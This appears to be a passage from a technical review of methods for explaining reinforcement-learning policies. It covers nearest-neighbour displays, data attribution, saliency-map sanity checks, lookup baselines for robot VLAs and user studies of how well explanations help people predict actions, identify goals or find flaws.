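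Something like this may explain a result in *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation*. The paper introduces an encoder trained to keep only what helps to predict rewards and future states, and compares it with DreamerV3, whose encoder also has to reconstruct the image. Nearest neighbours in DreamerV3's latent space tended to share the background scene rather than the arrangement of the cube. The two methods did not differ significantly in performance on object-handling tasks with realistic indoor backgrounds, although the new method used less than a third as many parameters. Someone who saw only the neighbours would have expected DreamerV3 to do much worse. The neighbours accurately showed what dominates its latent space, but its policy may use other information.

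### A policy that does decide by stored cases

The weights on stored cases are faithful if the policy actually computes its action from them. Sun, Hüyük and colleagues (2023), in *Accountability in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, built such a policy, the Accountable Offline Controller. It learns from a fixed recording and works as follows:

1. Train a network to predict the later reward from the present observation, the history and a possible action. The network's last layer before the output is called the belief, b, and the predicted reward is a linear function of b.
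2. At each time step, draw 100 random candidate actions and compute the belief for each.
3. For each candidate, find a small set of stored cases whose beliefs surround the candidate's belief, and the weights w₁, w₂, … with which they average to it. The weights are positive and sum to 1.
4. Discard the half of the candidates whose beliefs the stored cases reproduce worst.
5. Take the remaining action with the highest value of w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + …, where v₁, v₂, … are the rewards that followed in the stored cases.

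Suppose "step north" is a mixture of three stored cases with weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their later rewards were 10, 8 and 4. Its value is 5 + 2.4 + 0.8 = 8.2. If "attack" is a mixture of two cases with a value of 6.2, the soldier steps north. The weights are used directly in the calculation that chose the action, so nobody needs to check separately whether they are faithful. A full explanation also has to include the cases behind "attack", because the soldier would have attacked if those cases had high enough rewards.

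The reward is a linear function of the belief, so the same weights apply to both. If no mixture of the stored cases exactly reproduces a candidate's belief, the error in its value is at most a constant times the distance from the belief to the closest mixture. The controller therefore discards candidates whose beliefs are far from any mixture. On a pendulum task with a medium-sized recording, the average score was −1.25 with this step and −853 without it (closer to zero is better).

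The controller also performs well. With the smallest recording of the same task, it scored −1.39, about the same as the best conventional method's −1.50, while an ordinary nearest-neighbour controller scored −849. A version that only imitates was about as accurate as a neural network at predicting whether doctors would give oxygen therapy in a hospital dataset of more than 6,000 patients.

Sun and colleagues also tested whether the stored cases drive the behaviour, using a maze that the controller could cross through an upper or a lower gate. They changed how many trajectories were stored from an expert who had used the upper gate. The controller took the upper gate more often when they copied these trajectories, up to four times, and the lower gate more often when they deleted some, up to three quarters. It still reached the goal at a consistently high rate.

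A neural network learned the belief, and nobody can tell from it why a particular stored case got a weight of 0.5. Two patients might be close in belief because of their blood pressure or because of something irrelevant that happened to predict recovery, as with the birds and the JPEG files. The controller's explanations therefore accurately show which cases it used and how much each counted, but not what made those cases relevant.

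### Whether the stored cases caused the action

Most policies do not look up stored cases when they act. Their training data affected them only by changing the network's weights, so whether a case caused an action is a question about training. Data attribution tries to answer it by asking how the trained model would have differed without that case. For a policy trained on a dataset D, the effect of removing case z on action a in state s is

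effect = log π(a|s) after training on D without z − log π(a|s) after training on D.

A negative number means that the case had made the action more likely. The formula does not include similarity, so a neighbour that resembles the present state may have no effect and one that looks quite different may have a large effect.

Calculating this directly would require retraining the policy once for every case. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, instead use influence functions, which estimate how the trained policy would change if one case counted slightly more or less in training, and extrapolate from this to removing the case. Their "action influence" is the estimated effect of a recorded state and action on one of the policy's later actions. They are mainly interested in how a whole demonstration affects how often a robot succeeds. To estimate this, they run the policy, multiply the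 action influences in each run by 1 if the run succeeded and −1 if it failed, divide by the length of the run, and average over runs. By selecting demonstrations with this score, they trained some simulated robot policies to state-of-the-art performance on less than 33% of the data.

A demonstration's action influence differs from its effect on success. A demonstration in which the robot grips a cup badly might be the main cause of the policy's bad grip. That demonstration would have a high action influence but a negative effect on success. To explain why the robot gripped the cup as it did, we need the action influence.

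Even exact removal of single cases can mislead if the recording is repetitive. If 50 nearly identical frames all taught the soldier to step north, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, even though together they might be the whole reason it steps north. A better check for a display of five neighbours is to remove them and all similar cases, retrain, and compare the result with that of removing the same number of random cases. If the probability of stepping north is 0.85 originally, 0.84 after random removals and 0.60 without the neighbours and their near-copies, then these cases did contribute to the action. Training is partly random, so researchers need to train each version several times.

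### Removing a case in reinforcement learning

In behavioural cloning, the demonstrations stay the same whatever the policy learns, but in reinforcement learning the policy generates its own data, so removing an early case also changes which cases come later. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) distinguishes two ways to remove the effect of one case. "Replay" trains on the rest of the recording unchanged, while "intervention" lets the changed learner collect new data from that point on.

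The two can even have opposite signs, as Rege shows with an example of a learner that chooses between two options. In a simpler, invented example, the soldier attacks a skeleton at night early in training and wins. The win leads it to attack at night six more times, and it loses every time. Suppose its tendency to attack at night starts at 0, and each win adds 1 while each loss subtracts 1. The tendency ends at −5. In a replay without the first win, the six losses remain and the tendency ends at −6, so the win seems to have raised it by 1. In an intervention that removes the win, the soldier never attacks at night again, so it avoids the six losses and its tendency ends at 0, which shows that the win actually lowered the tendency by 5.

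Rege proved that replay does not in general determine the result of an intervention, even if the replay result is known for every possible continuation of the recording. The recording is enough in some simpler settings, where the learner affects future data only through known action probabilities and the recording covers the relevant actions. So for most policies trained by reinforcement learning, a nearest-neighbour display cannot show whether a stored case caused an action. Finding out requires rerunning the training from that case onward, which takes a lot of compute.

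### Similar demonstrations and useful demonstrations

Some robot policies take demonstrations as input while they act. The policy in *Similar Is Not Useful* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) looks up the four most similar demonstration frames at each step and uses them to choose its action. Researchers can therefore swap the demonstrations without retraining the policy. This directly tests whether the most similar cases matter most, though it doesn't test the effect of removing cases from training.

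The policy clearly depends on its demonstrations. On tasks that it had trained on, replacing the demonstrations with those for a different task reduced its success rate from 87.9% to 1.7%. To find out which demonstrations helped, Li and colleagues drew 60 random sets of five from the 20 available for each task, ran the policy ten times with each set, and estimated how much each demonstration contributed to success. They then compared several ways of choosing five demonstrations on new starting positions, with 760 attempts for each over 19 tasks:

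| Demonstrations available to the policy | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Five with the highest measured usefulness | 66.4% |
| Five most similar to the starting scene | 55.7% |
| Five at random | 55.5% |
| Five with the lowest measured usefulness | 43.8% |

Choosing demonstrations by similarity was no better than choosing them at random. For a task of putting a wine bottle on a rack, the most similar demonstration ranked 19th of 20 for usefulness. Rankings of single demonstrations are noisy, though, and the averages in the table are much stronger evidence. Similarity picked out the right task when the tasks had different scenes, but it did no better than chance when two tasks shared a scene and differed only in their goal.

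These results show whether the policy succeeded, but not why it took individual actions. The similarity measure also came from a general-purpose image encoder, and one based on the policy's own network might work better. Still, if the most similar demonstrations are no more useful than random ones even when the policy has access to them, there is little reason to assume that the most similar training cases had the most effect on a policy without that access.

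### Lookup as a rival to trained robot policies

Perhaps the strongest argument for explaining policies by similar cases is that looking up similar cases can work almost as well as the policies themselves. In *How Much of Your VLA is kNN*, Grachev, LaRocque and Moured (2026) compared lookup with nine vision-language-action models (VLAs), which are large pretrained networks that control a robot from camera images and a written instruction. They stored every second frame of 1,693 demonstrations (about 137,000 frames), along with the actions that followed each frame. At each decision, their simplest method finds the eight nearest frames from demonstrations of the same task, at most one per demonstration, and carries out a weighted average of their actions. It encodes the frames with an ordinary image classifier that was never trained on robot data. A second version searches all the demonstrations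 and also compares the arm's position, the instruction, the elapsed time and recent history.

They ran 2,000 attempts per method on LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tasks, and 420 on LIBERO-Plus, which changes things like the camera angle, the wording or the arrangement of objects. The table shows both versions of lookup and three of the nine VLAs.

| Method | LIBERO | LIBERO-Plus |
|---|---|---|
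| Lookup, images only | 88.7% | 75.5% |
| Lookup, all information | 91.7% | 82.4% |
| π0.5 | 97.7% | 85.5% |
| π0-FAST | 90.6% | 25.7% |
| SmolVLA | 82.2% | 27.9% |

Lookup is a valuable baseline, as is the rule that repeats the previous action. If lookup succeeds 92% of the time, a policy's 95% success rate is weak evidence that it can do much more than reuse its demonstrations. But lookup's success fell to 77.4% with a tenth of the demonstrations, to 57.2% with raw pixels in place of the encoder, and to 78.6% when it used only the nearest frame.

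A VLA can succeed as often as lookup on LIBERO without working by lookup. π0-FAST and the fuller version of lookup are within about a percentage point of each other on LIBERO but 57 points apart on LIBERO-Plus, so π0-FAST isn't doing this kind of lookup.

Grachev and colleagues also measured how well lookup predicted the individual actions of eight of the VLAs, in the states each one reached. R² ranged from 0.63 to 0.93. Lookup predicted the demonstrators' own actions in held-out demonstrations with an R² of 0.78, so several VLAs were closer to lookup than the people were. We would expect this from any good imitator, whether or not it works by retrieval. Demonstrators vary from one attempt to the next. Training a network and averaging eight neighbours both smooth out this variation, so their outputs should resemble each other more than either resembles a single demonstration. Grachev and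 colleagues conclude only that the VLAs' actions stay close to the demonstrated ones.

One of their results counts directly against retrieval. They repeated the lookup using each VLA's internal activations as the encoder, before and after the VLA's training on LIBERO. For the VLA π0, lookup succeeded 86.9% of the time before this training and only 17.9% after it, while the trained π0 itself succeeded 71.9% of the time. The trained π0 therefore can't be choosing its actions by finding neighbours in that layer, at least not with the distance the researchers used. Its neighbours came from the right task but the wrong moment in it, so a display of them would have looked reasonable but been misleading.

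To test properly whether a policy works by reusing particular demonstrations, one would change the actions in those demonstrations and retrain the policy. If it does reuse them, its action in the current state should change in the same way, and changing the actions in the same number of other demonstrations should not have this effect.

### Saliency maps and random weights

A saliency map can look right because it highlights whatever stands out in the image, whether or not the network responds to it. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) illustrated this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* with an edge detector, a simple program that outlines the objects in a picture. Its output closely resembles the maps that some saliency methods produce, even though it uses no neural network.

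Their weight-randomization test checks whether a method depends on what the network has learned. They made a map for an image classifier, replaced the weights of the layer nearest the output with random numbers, and made the map again. They repeated this layer by layer until the whole network was random and could no longer classify anything. A map that is meant to show the network's reasons should change a great deal, because randomizing the weights erases what the network learned.

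Plain gradients and GradCAM, which works from the last convolutional layer, both passed. Guided backpropagation failed, because its maps barely changed even when every weight was random. It is a variant of the gradient method that discards negative values on the way back through the network, which makes its maps sharper and more attractive. Some other methods, including integrated gradients, fell in between. The outline of a bird remained visible in their maps after several layers had become random, so someone judging by eye would have missed that the signs of the values no longer bore any relation to the original map.

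In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network to memorize them. Such a network can't have learned what a handwritten zero looks like, only which arbitrary label goes with each image. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit.

Applying the test to the soldier would mean replacing the policy's weights with random numbers and making the map again. If the new map still highlights the villager and the skeleton, the original map is not evidence that the policy attends to them. Researchers still use the test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a new image classifier, and *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* applies it to 1,000 states from each of four games.

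Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that a method may fail the check because of the images used. If an image contains only a digit on a black background, a trained network and a random one may both respond mainly to the digit, so a correct map would look the same for both. To avoid this, they used tasks in which the relevant part of the image is known. In one, each image combined two photographs, only one of which determined the label. The maps from guided backpropagation then did differ between the networks. Like those from plain gradients, they highlighted both photographs for the untrained network and only the relevant one for the trained network.

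This partly restores the case for guided backpropagation, but it also weakens the test. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that passing the test may not be enough to separate good methods from bad ones. A map can depend on the weights and still highlight the wrong feature. The objection probably matters less for game-playing policies, because most screens contain several objects and a trained policy need not respond to all of them.

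### The same test for neighbours

In *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (2020), Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues applied weight randomization to nearest-neighbour explanations of classifiers. For each input, they ranked all the training cases by similarity, once with the trained network and once with one that had random weights. If the two rankings are nearly the same, the similarity measure depends little on what the network learned.

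They added two tests of plausibility. The first checks whether the nearest case belongs to the class the network predicted. For the second, they randomly merged the original classes into two large ones, trained a network to tell those two apart, and checked whether the nearest case came from the same original class as the input. If cats and frogs are both in class A, a frog is a poor explanation of why a cat is in class A. The table shows five of the fourteen measures they tested.

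| Similarity measure | Weight randomization | Same class | Same original class after merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between raw inputs | Failed | 61.5% | 64.4% |
| Distance in the last hidden layer | Passed | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| Distance over all hidden layers | Failed | 84.8% | 69.1% |
| Influence function | Passed | 37.2% | 30.9% |
| Cosine between gradients | Passed | 99.6% | 75.3% |

Good-looking neighbours are weak evidence. When distance was measured over all hidden layers, the nearest case had the right class 85% of the time, but an untrained network ranked the cases in much the same order. Distance in the last hidden layer depends on training, but it was no better than raw pixels at finding cases with the same original class. That layer keeps what the network needs for its output and may discard the rest. For the soldier, neighbours in that layer would tend to be other steps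 north, whether taken to reach a villager or to escape.

The cosine between gradients did best on all three tests. It compares the directions in which two cases would push the network's weights if the network trained on them. Influence functions are also designed to estimate the effect of training cases, but their top-ranked case usually had the wrong class. They may still estimate this effect well. The case that most influences an output may be one that no person would call similar, and a plausibility test would score the method poorly for choosing it.

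### What inspection does well

Looking at examples is still a good way to find faults that nobody thought to measure. Researchers can see within a minute if all five neighbours of every query come from the same room, which would mean that the encoder's distances mostly reflect the room. Elhadri and colleagues describe work in which people inspected a model's prototypes and removed those that showed irrelevant background. Grachev and colleagues plotted the internal activations of π0 and saw that training had collapsed them into one cluster per task, which is consistent with the failure of lookup in that layer.

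Inspection also suggests hypotheses. Someone who notices that the soldier's neighbours all have low health can then test whether health matters. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, recommend using saliency maps as a source of hypotheses, not as explanations. They found that the claims people draw from such maps are often impossible to falsify. A claim such as "the policy attends to the villager" is testable only if it includes a prediction of what the policy will do if the villager moves.

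### Cheap improvements

One way to make a display much more informative, without retraining a policy or recruiting users, is to choose its examples at random. Suppose a display looks convincing for only 20% of queries. An author who picks five examples can easily fill a figure with convincing ones. If a program draws the five at random, the chance that all look convincing is 0.2⁵, about 1 in 3,000. Random examples also let readers estimate roughly how often the display fails. If 20 random examples all look convincing, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, at the 95% confidence level.

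The people who judge the examples should not know which method produced them, because researchers who have spent a year on an encoder will find its neighbours more sensible than a stranger would. The researchers can mix displays from several methods, remove the labels, and ask colleagues from another project whether the cases in each display show the same situation. Some displays should contain random cases, to measure how often raters see a resemblance that isn't there. Even with these precautions, the ratings only establish that the cases look alike.

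One of the methods compared should be an untrained encoder, a network with the same design and random weights. Its neighbours will often look good, because even a random network produces similar numbers for similar images. If raters can't tell its displays from those of the trained encoder, the resemblance between neighbours comes from the images and is not evidence of what the policy has learned. It also helps to report how many neighbours the two encoders share.

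The most useful addition is probably a count of how often the policy acts alike on the neighbours, a simpler relative of the consistency measures of Dasgupta and colleagues. For n queries with k neighbours each,

action agreement = (number of neighbours on which the policy takes the same action as on the query) ÷ (n × k).

Researchers should run the policy on each neighbour to get its action, because the stored action may come from a human demonstrator or an earlier stage of training. They also need the agreement expected by chance, which is the sum of the squared action frequencies. If the soldier steps north in 40% of states, south in 20%, east and west in 15% each, and attacks in 10%, two random states get the same action 25.5% of the time. An agreement of 80% is well above chance, but if the untrained encoder reaches 75%, training has added little.

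For continuous actions, Grachev and colleagues offer a similar score, called local action consistency:

LAC = 1 − (average squared difference in action between the query and its neighbours) ÷ (average squared difference between the query and all cases of the same task).

The score is 1 if the neighbours have exactly the query's action and 0 if their actions are no closer to it than those of other cases of the task. They compute it from the demonstrators' actions, but the policy's actions can be used instead. The collapsed layer of π0 scored 0.55, while every other encoder they tested scored between 0.76 and 0.88. The score did not reliably rank encoders of similar quality, so it is better for finding broken encoders than for choosing between good ones.

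As in the earlier example of the hurt soldier, high agreement can hide different reasons for the same action. Disagreements are often more informative. If the soldier steps north in one frame and attacks in a nearly identical one, and the policy uses no memory or randomness, something in the small difference between the frames must explain the change. Printing such pairs gives readers a short list of candidate differences, which they can test by changing one at a time.

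## User studies: what people can do with an explanation

An explanation that looks sensible to the researchers who made it may not help anyone else. User studies test this by giving people explanations and recording their opinions or their performance on a task. The choice of measure largely determines what a study can establish.

Gyevnar and Towers distinguish subjective measures, such as self-reported confidence or understanding, from objective ones, which score what participants do. They point out that researchers often declare an explanation successful because people rated it highly, without testing whether it served its purpose. Ratings may also depend on who answers and how the questions are worded. Gyevnar and Towers would rather measure whether an explanation is actionable, meaning it can change what people do.

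Gyevnar and Towers list five objective measures for people who debug an agent. Four test whether participants can predict the agent's next action, its overall goal or its next sub-goal, or work out what would have to change in the state for the agent to act differently. The fifth is how long participants take to answer, although times are noisy. For people who work alongside an agent, Gyevnar and Towers suggest measuring the team's score and how often its members get in each other's way. Their list leaves out finding a flaw, which other researchers have tested and which is often why people want an explanation.

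| Measure | What participants do | What success would show |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction or trust | Rate the explanation or the policy | The explanation is convincing |
| Next action | Predict what the agent does in a given state | People can work out actions from the explanation in states like those tested |
| Goal | Pick the agent's goal from a list | The explanation tells people what the agent does over many steps |
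| Effect of a change | Choose a change to the state that would alter the action | The explanation points to something the action depends on |
| Flaw | Decide which agent is faulty, and how | The explanation reveals a fact about the policy that people would otherwise miss |

These scores are hard to interpret without a comparison. Even without seeing an explanation, most people would guess that a soldier steps towards a threatened villager. Gyevnar and Towers therefore recommend that every study include a condition with no explanation.

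### Trust in an untrustworthy model

Lakkaraju and Bastani showed that trust can be a badly misleading measure of quality. They asked 47 law students which of 37 features a model should use, and which it should leave out, to predict whether a defendant would flee or commit another crime if released. The students most wanted to exclude race and gender, and most wanted to include earlier time in jail and earlier failures to appear in court. The researchers then built a bail model, a readable set of rules, that used race and gender and ignored the other two features.

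In the main study, 41 of the students saw either the model's own rules or one of three surrogates. They then said whether they would trust the underlying model enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Agreement with the model | Race and gender | Jail and court record | Would deploy the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 100% | Included | Left out | 9.1% |
| First surrogate | 98.9% | Included | Included | 10% |
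| Second surrogate | 97.3% | Left out | Left out | 70% |
| Third surrogate | 98.2% | Left out | Included | 88% |

Each group had only about ten people, so the percentages are rough, but the gap between 10% and 70% is too large to be explained by chance. The researchers had warned the students that the explanations described correlations, not causes. The students' written reasons mostly concerned whether race and gender appeared.

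High fidelity and favourable ratings, which many papers report together, don't cover each other's weaknesses here. Suppose a researcher requires a fidelity of at least 97% and then picks the surrogate that users like best. All three surrogates pass, and the users pick the third, which leaves out race and gender, the two inputs that made the model objectionable, and adds two that the model ignores. Fidelity stays high because correlated features stand in for race and gender, and the users can't spot the problem because they have never seen the model. On trust alone, the model's own rules would have come last, although no explanation could be more accurate.

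Lakkaraju and Bastani also proved a general condition under which this can happen. Call a model or surrogate acceptable if it includes the features people want and leaves out the ones they reject. Let L(f, g) be the share of cases in which f and g give different outputs, and define:

- B is the model, and E is its best surrogate of any kind.
- B₊ is the acceptable model closest to B, and ε_R = L(B₊, B).
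- E₊ is the best acceptable surrogate of B₊, and ε_A is how much larger its error on B₊ is than that of the best surrogate of any kind.

Then

L(E₊, B) ≤ L(E, B) + 2ε_R + ε_A.

The proof adds three bounds. First, E₊ differs from B in at most L(E₊, B₊) + ε_R of cases. Second, L(E₊, B₊) is at most L(E, B₊) + ε_A, since E can't match B₊ more closely than the best surrogate of B₊ does. Third, L(E, B₊) is at most L(E, B) + ε_R. If L(E, B), ε_R and ε_A are 1%, 0.5% and 0.2%, there is an acceptable surrogate with a fidelity of at least 97.8%. So if acceptable features can stand in for the rejected ones, users who demand both high fidelity and sensible reasons can get a surrogate that meets both demands but hides what the model does. The same holds for a policy with a short list of actions.

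The other six students could explore different explanations of the model interactively, such as by asking how it treats defendants of different races. Only one of the six trusted it. Six people are too few to support a firm conclusion, but the result fits the idea that people judge a model better when they can choose the questions.

### Predicting the next action

When people are asked to predict an agent's action, their answers can be marked right or wrong, unlike trust ratings. The test is also easy to set up, since it needs only the policy and some states. Gyevnar and Towers object that the action may be easy to guess, that the explanation can't mention it, and that one action out of hundreds reveals little about the agent's goal. In some games the task may also be too hard. *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* cites earlier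 work in which people with explanations sometimes predicted worse than random guessing, because the agents succeeded in ways people found unintuitive.

When the explanation is a surrogate, it also matters whether participants predict the surrogate's action or the policy's. In *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, Qian and Zhao (2026) fitted decision trees to policies for two Atari games. They showed 30 people with training in reinforcement learning a tree and states from one of the games, Ms. Pac-Man. Participants inferred which action the tree would choose, and an answer was correct if it matched the tree's output. The study also recorded response times and, after four trials, asked participants how much they trusted the tree.

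This tests whether people can read the tree, not whether the tree reflects how the policy chooses actions. The tree's inputs are 16 numbers that a network extracts from the screen, and Qian and Zhao acknowledge that these have no explicit meaning. In their worked example, the reader checks whether feature 12 is at most 14,173.283, makes two similar comparisons and arrives at action 7. Someone could do this perfectly without learning anything about ghosts or pellets. Qian and Zhao nevertheless conclude that the method substantially improves human understanding of the agent's behaviour.

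Suppose participants read a tree correctly 95% of the time, and the tree matches the policy in 80% of states. If the two kinds of error are independent, participants predict the policy correctly about 76% of the time. One of Qian and Zhao's trees, for the game Road Runner, matched its policy in 54.7% of states. Researchers could score answers against the policy's action as well as the tree's with almost no extra work, because they can run the policy on the same states.

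*(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez, 2022) largely avoided this problem by using trees that matched their policies in at least 99% of sampled states. The policies were randomly generated rules for moving around a maze, not trained agents. The study tested whether a contrastive explanation, which describes how a policy differs from one the reader already knows, is easier to use than a complete one. People often explain things by contrast, and leaving out what the reader already knows can shorten an explanation.

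The known policy belonged to a character called Alice, who moves up in one half of the maze, down in the other half, and stays put if something blocks her way. Every branch of a complete tree ends in an action, while some branches of a contrastive tree end in "same as Alice" instead. The researchers recruited 87 people online and excluded 36 who failed the practice questions twice. The remaining participants predicted the agent's action in eight states, four with each kind of tree. The trees were either small, with four or five endpoints, or large, with nine or ten.

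Contrastive trees were never significantly better. People answered faster with complete trees when both trees were large and when the complete tree was the smaller one. They also found the task easier whenever the complete tree was small. When the contrastive tree was the smaller one, neither speed nor difficulty differed significantly. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that contrastive trees may be harder to use because people have to remember Alice's rule. They also expect that contrastive trees might compare better when the complete tree is too large to fit on a screen.

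Every tree was almost perfectly accurate, so the study measures how readable each format is. All participants had passed a practice test, and no tree had more than ten endpoints, but participants' predictions were still wrong in 8% to 28% of cases, depending on the kind and size of the tree.

### Identifying the goal

An agent's goal is more useful than its next action for understanding its behaviour over a whole game. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) tested whether people can identify an agent's goal from an explanation. (XRL stands for explainable reinforcement learning.) They trained four agents to play Ms. Pac-Man, each with a different reward. One earned reward for eating dots, one for eating energy pills and the ghosts the pills make edible, and one for staying alive. The fourth lost reward for every moment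 it survived, so its goal was to lose a life quickly.

The researchers recruited 100 people online. Participants answered four questions for each of four kinds of explanation. In each question, they saw an explanation of an agent's decision and picked the agent's goal from the list. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. Participants also rated, from 1 to 5, how well each kind of explanation helped them understand the agent's goal.

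| Explanation | What it consists of | Correct goal | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar past case | Video of what the agent did from a similar moment in training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Expected rewards | Text and chart of the reward expected at each of the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Next action | Sentence naming the action the agent takes next | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | Screen with the parts that most influence the next action highlighted | 22.5% | 3.23 |

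The sentence naming the next action explains almost nothing, and Gyevnar and Towers suggest using such a sentence as a baseline. Participants still rated it nearly as highly as the videos. The chart of expected rewards led to more correct answers than the sentence but received the lowest rating, so ranking the methods by rating would have put the second-best one last.

Participants' confidence was also a poor guide to whether they were right. When they felt "very confident", they were right 60% of the time with the videos, but only 24% with the saliency maps and 21% with the sentence. The last two rates are no better than guessing, so someone debugging an agent with the saliency maps or the sentence could feel very confident in a wrong answer.

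Accuracy varied by goal. With the chart of expected rewards, people were right 50.5% of the time about the agent whose goal was to lose a life, probably because it was the only one with negative rewards. They averaged about 30% on the other three goals. With the sentence naming the next action, people did best on the survival goal, at 46.5%, and averaged about 23% on the others. The survival score partly reflects a preference for that answer, which people chose 144 times out of 400.

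With saliency maps, participants' most common answer was wrong for all four goals. Towers and colleagues suggest that the features people consider important for a given goal differ from those the network uses. The wrong answers don't show that the maps were unfaithful, because a faithful map might highlight a ghost whether the agent's goal is to eat it, escape from it or be caught by it.

The videos did best, but they show the agent's behaviour, and anyone who sees an agent eat an energy pill and chase ghosts can guess its goal without learning how the network picks its moves. So the result is good evidence that people can learn from similar cases what an agent tends to do, but weak evidence that they learn why it takes a particular action. A fifth condition in which participants watched the agent play on from the present moment would have made the study more informative.

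Towers and colleagues also assume that each agent learned the goal it was rewarded for. They count an answer as correct if it matches the reward used in training, but an agent can learn a different goal, as in CoinRun. A participant who correctly answered "get to the right-hand end" for the CoinRun agent would have been marked wrong. Researchers can guard against this by checking that each agent still pursues the rewarded goal in situations where other goals would lead it to act differently.

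The researchers also acknowledge that they asked only four questions per method, that some participants said they found the task or the explanations confusing, and that they did not check whether people were still paying attention later in the survey.

### Finding a flaw

In *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, Olson, Khanna and colleagues gave people a more practical task. They trained two agents to play Space Invaders, in which a ship shoots at descending aliens from behind barriers. One agent was normal, and the other could not see its ship's position because the researchers had masked that part of the screen. The two had almost the same average score, and people could not reliably tell them apart by watching them play. Other faults were too easy to spot or had no effect. For example, an agent that couldn't see half the screen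 stayed in the other half, and one that couldn't see the barriers learned where they were.

The study compared two kinds of explanation. Both showed the current screen next to a comparison screen on which the agent would act differently, with the differences highlighted. In the first kind, a neural network generated the comparison screen by changing the current one as little as possible. In the second, the comparison screen was a stored frame in which the agent had taken a different action, chosen because it was the closest such frame to the current one in the agent's latent space.

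Sixty non-experts in machine learning took part, 30 with each kind of explanation. They played the game for five minutes, watched a video of each agent, and said which agent was faulty and whether it was blind to the aliens, the bullets, the ship or the barriers. They then viewed 20 explanations, ten for each agent, and noted which objects the agent seemed to pay attention to. After seeing a chart of their own notes, they answered the first two questions again.

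| Explanation | Found the faulty agent before | Found it after | Also named the flaw after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated screens | 17 of 30 | 27 of 30 | 18 of 30 |
| Nearest stored frames | 19 of 30 | 14 of 30 | 5 of 30 |

Generated screens helped a great deal. Nearest frames did not help people find the faulty agent and may have made them worse at it, although the drop from 19 to 14 was not statistically significant. The paper states in one passage that both kinds of explanation improved identification, but this is inconsistent with the counts for nearest frames. Someone guessing both the agent and the flaw would get both right 12.5% of the time, or about four people in 30, so five is hardly better than chance.

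All 60 participants nevertheless reported that the explanations were useful. Realism was also a misleading sign of usefulness. In a separate study with 30 people, real frames scored 4.97 out of 6 for looking real and generated screens scored 4.00. Yet the nearest frames, which were real, were less useful than the generated screens.

Olson and colleagues think the stored frames failed because many differed too much from the current screen. Some had extra aliens, and some came from a different stage of the game. In one, the ship had moved, which suggested that the faulty agent could see it. The generated screens differed much less from the current screen, and the ship never moved in those generated for the faulty agent.

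Similar cases did best in Ms. Pac-Man and worst in Space Invaders, but the two studies used them differently. In Ms. Pac-Man, people watched a video of the agent acting after a similar moment, which is a good way to see the agent's goal. In Space Invaders, they had to compare two still frames and work out which of many differences had changed the action. Neither result is enough to tell whether nearest-neighbour explanations are useful in general.

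This study comes closest of those in this section to testing faithfulness. The agent really is blind to its ship, and 18 people identified this from the generated screens, while nobody did from the videos. The screens must therefore have contained true information about what the policy responds to.

Two features of the study limit this result. The researchers set one of the generator's settings to 100 for the faulty agent to make the changes easier to see, although 50 worked well for most of their agents. The two agents' screens may therefore have looked different partly because of the setting, which could have helped participants pick out the faulty agent, though not identify the ship as the problem. Participants also knew that exactly one agent was faulty and had a list of four possible faults, which people inspecting a policy before deployment don't have.

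### The case for testing on people

These studies show that user approval is a poor guide to whether an explanation is true. Researchers still need to test explanations on users, though, because an explanation that nobody can use has failed, however faithful it is. For example, a printout of all the weights in a policy's network includes everything that determines its actions, yet nobody could predict a single step from it.

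Much smaller explanations can fail in the same way. In the maze study, more than a third of the people recruited could not pass a practice test on reading small decision trees. In the Ms. Pac-Man study, people found the chart of expected rewards the hardest to understand, possibly because reading it requires knowing what a reward is and how agents learn from it. Fidelity scores don't reveal such problems, and researchers who read trees and reward charts every day would find them hard to notice.

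Explanations can also do harm by making people confident in wrong answers or willing to deploy a model they would otherwise reject. Measuring this harm requires testing explanations with people, preferably those who will use them. Gyevnar and Towers note that an explanation designed to help a researcher find a bug may not help an end user decide when to trust the agent.

If people in a user study do well on a task with an explanation and worse without it, the explanation was informative about what the task tested. A poor result does not show that an explanation is unfaithful, because people may have misread a true one.

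### Language models as stand-in users

Studies with people are slow. Comparing four explanation methods at ten settings each means testing 40 versions. At 400 answers per version, as in the Ms. Pac-Man study, that would take 16,000 answers. A faster option is to use a language model as the participant. The researcher gives the model an explanation, has it predict what the explained system will do, and scores the predictions.

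*ALMANACS* (2023) is an automated benchmark of this kind for explanations of language models. It measures simulatability, which it describes as a necessary condition for an explanation to be faithful and complete. If an explanation correctly gives all the reasons for a system's behaviour, a reader should be able to use it to predict that behaviour. The benchmark tested four kinds of explanation on two language models: counterfactuals, written rationales, attention, and integrated gradients. The last two score parts of the input by importance. Averaged over all topics, none of the four led to better predictions than a control with no explanation.

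This result may mean that the explanations contained little useful information, or that the language model reading them couldn't use what they contained. The benchmark alone can't show which is true. *ALMANACS* describes human evaluation as the gold standard and its own tests as a way to speed up development.

A stand-in can also be too capable. A language model might accurately follow a tree with 2,000 endpoints, so an explanation that no person could use would pass the test. It might learn to use an accidental signal, such as a highlighted corner pixel that always accompanies an attack. It may also predict the agent's moves in a popular game from its training data, without using the explanation, which is another reason to include a control. Its answers also don't show whether a law student would trust a bail model.

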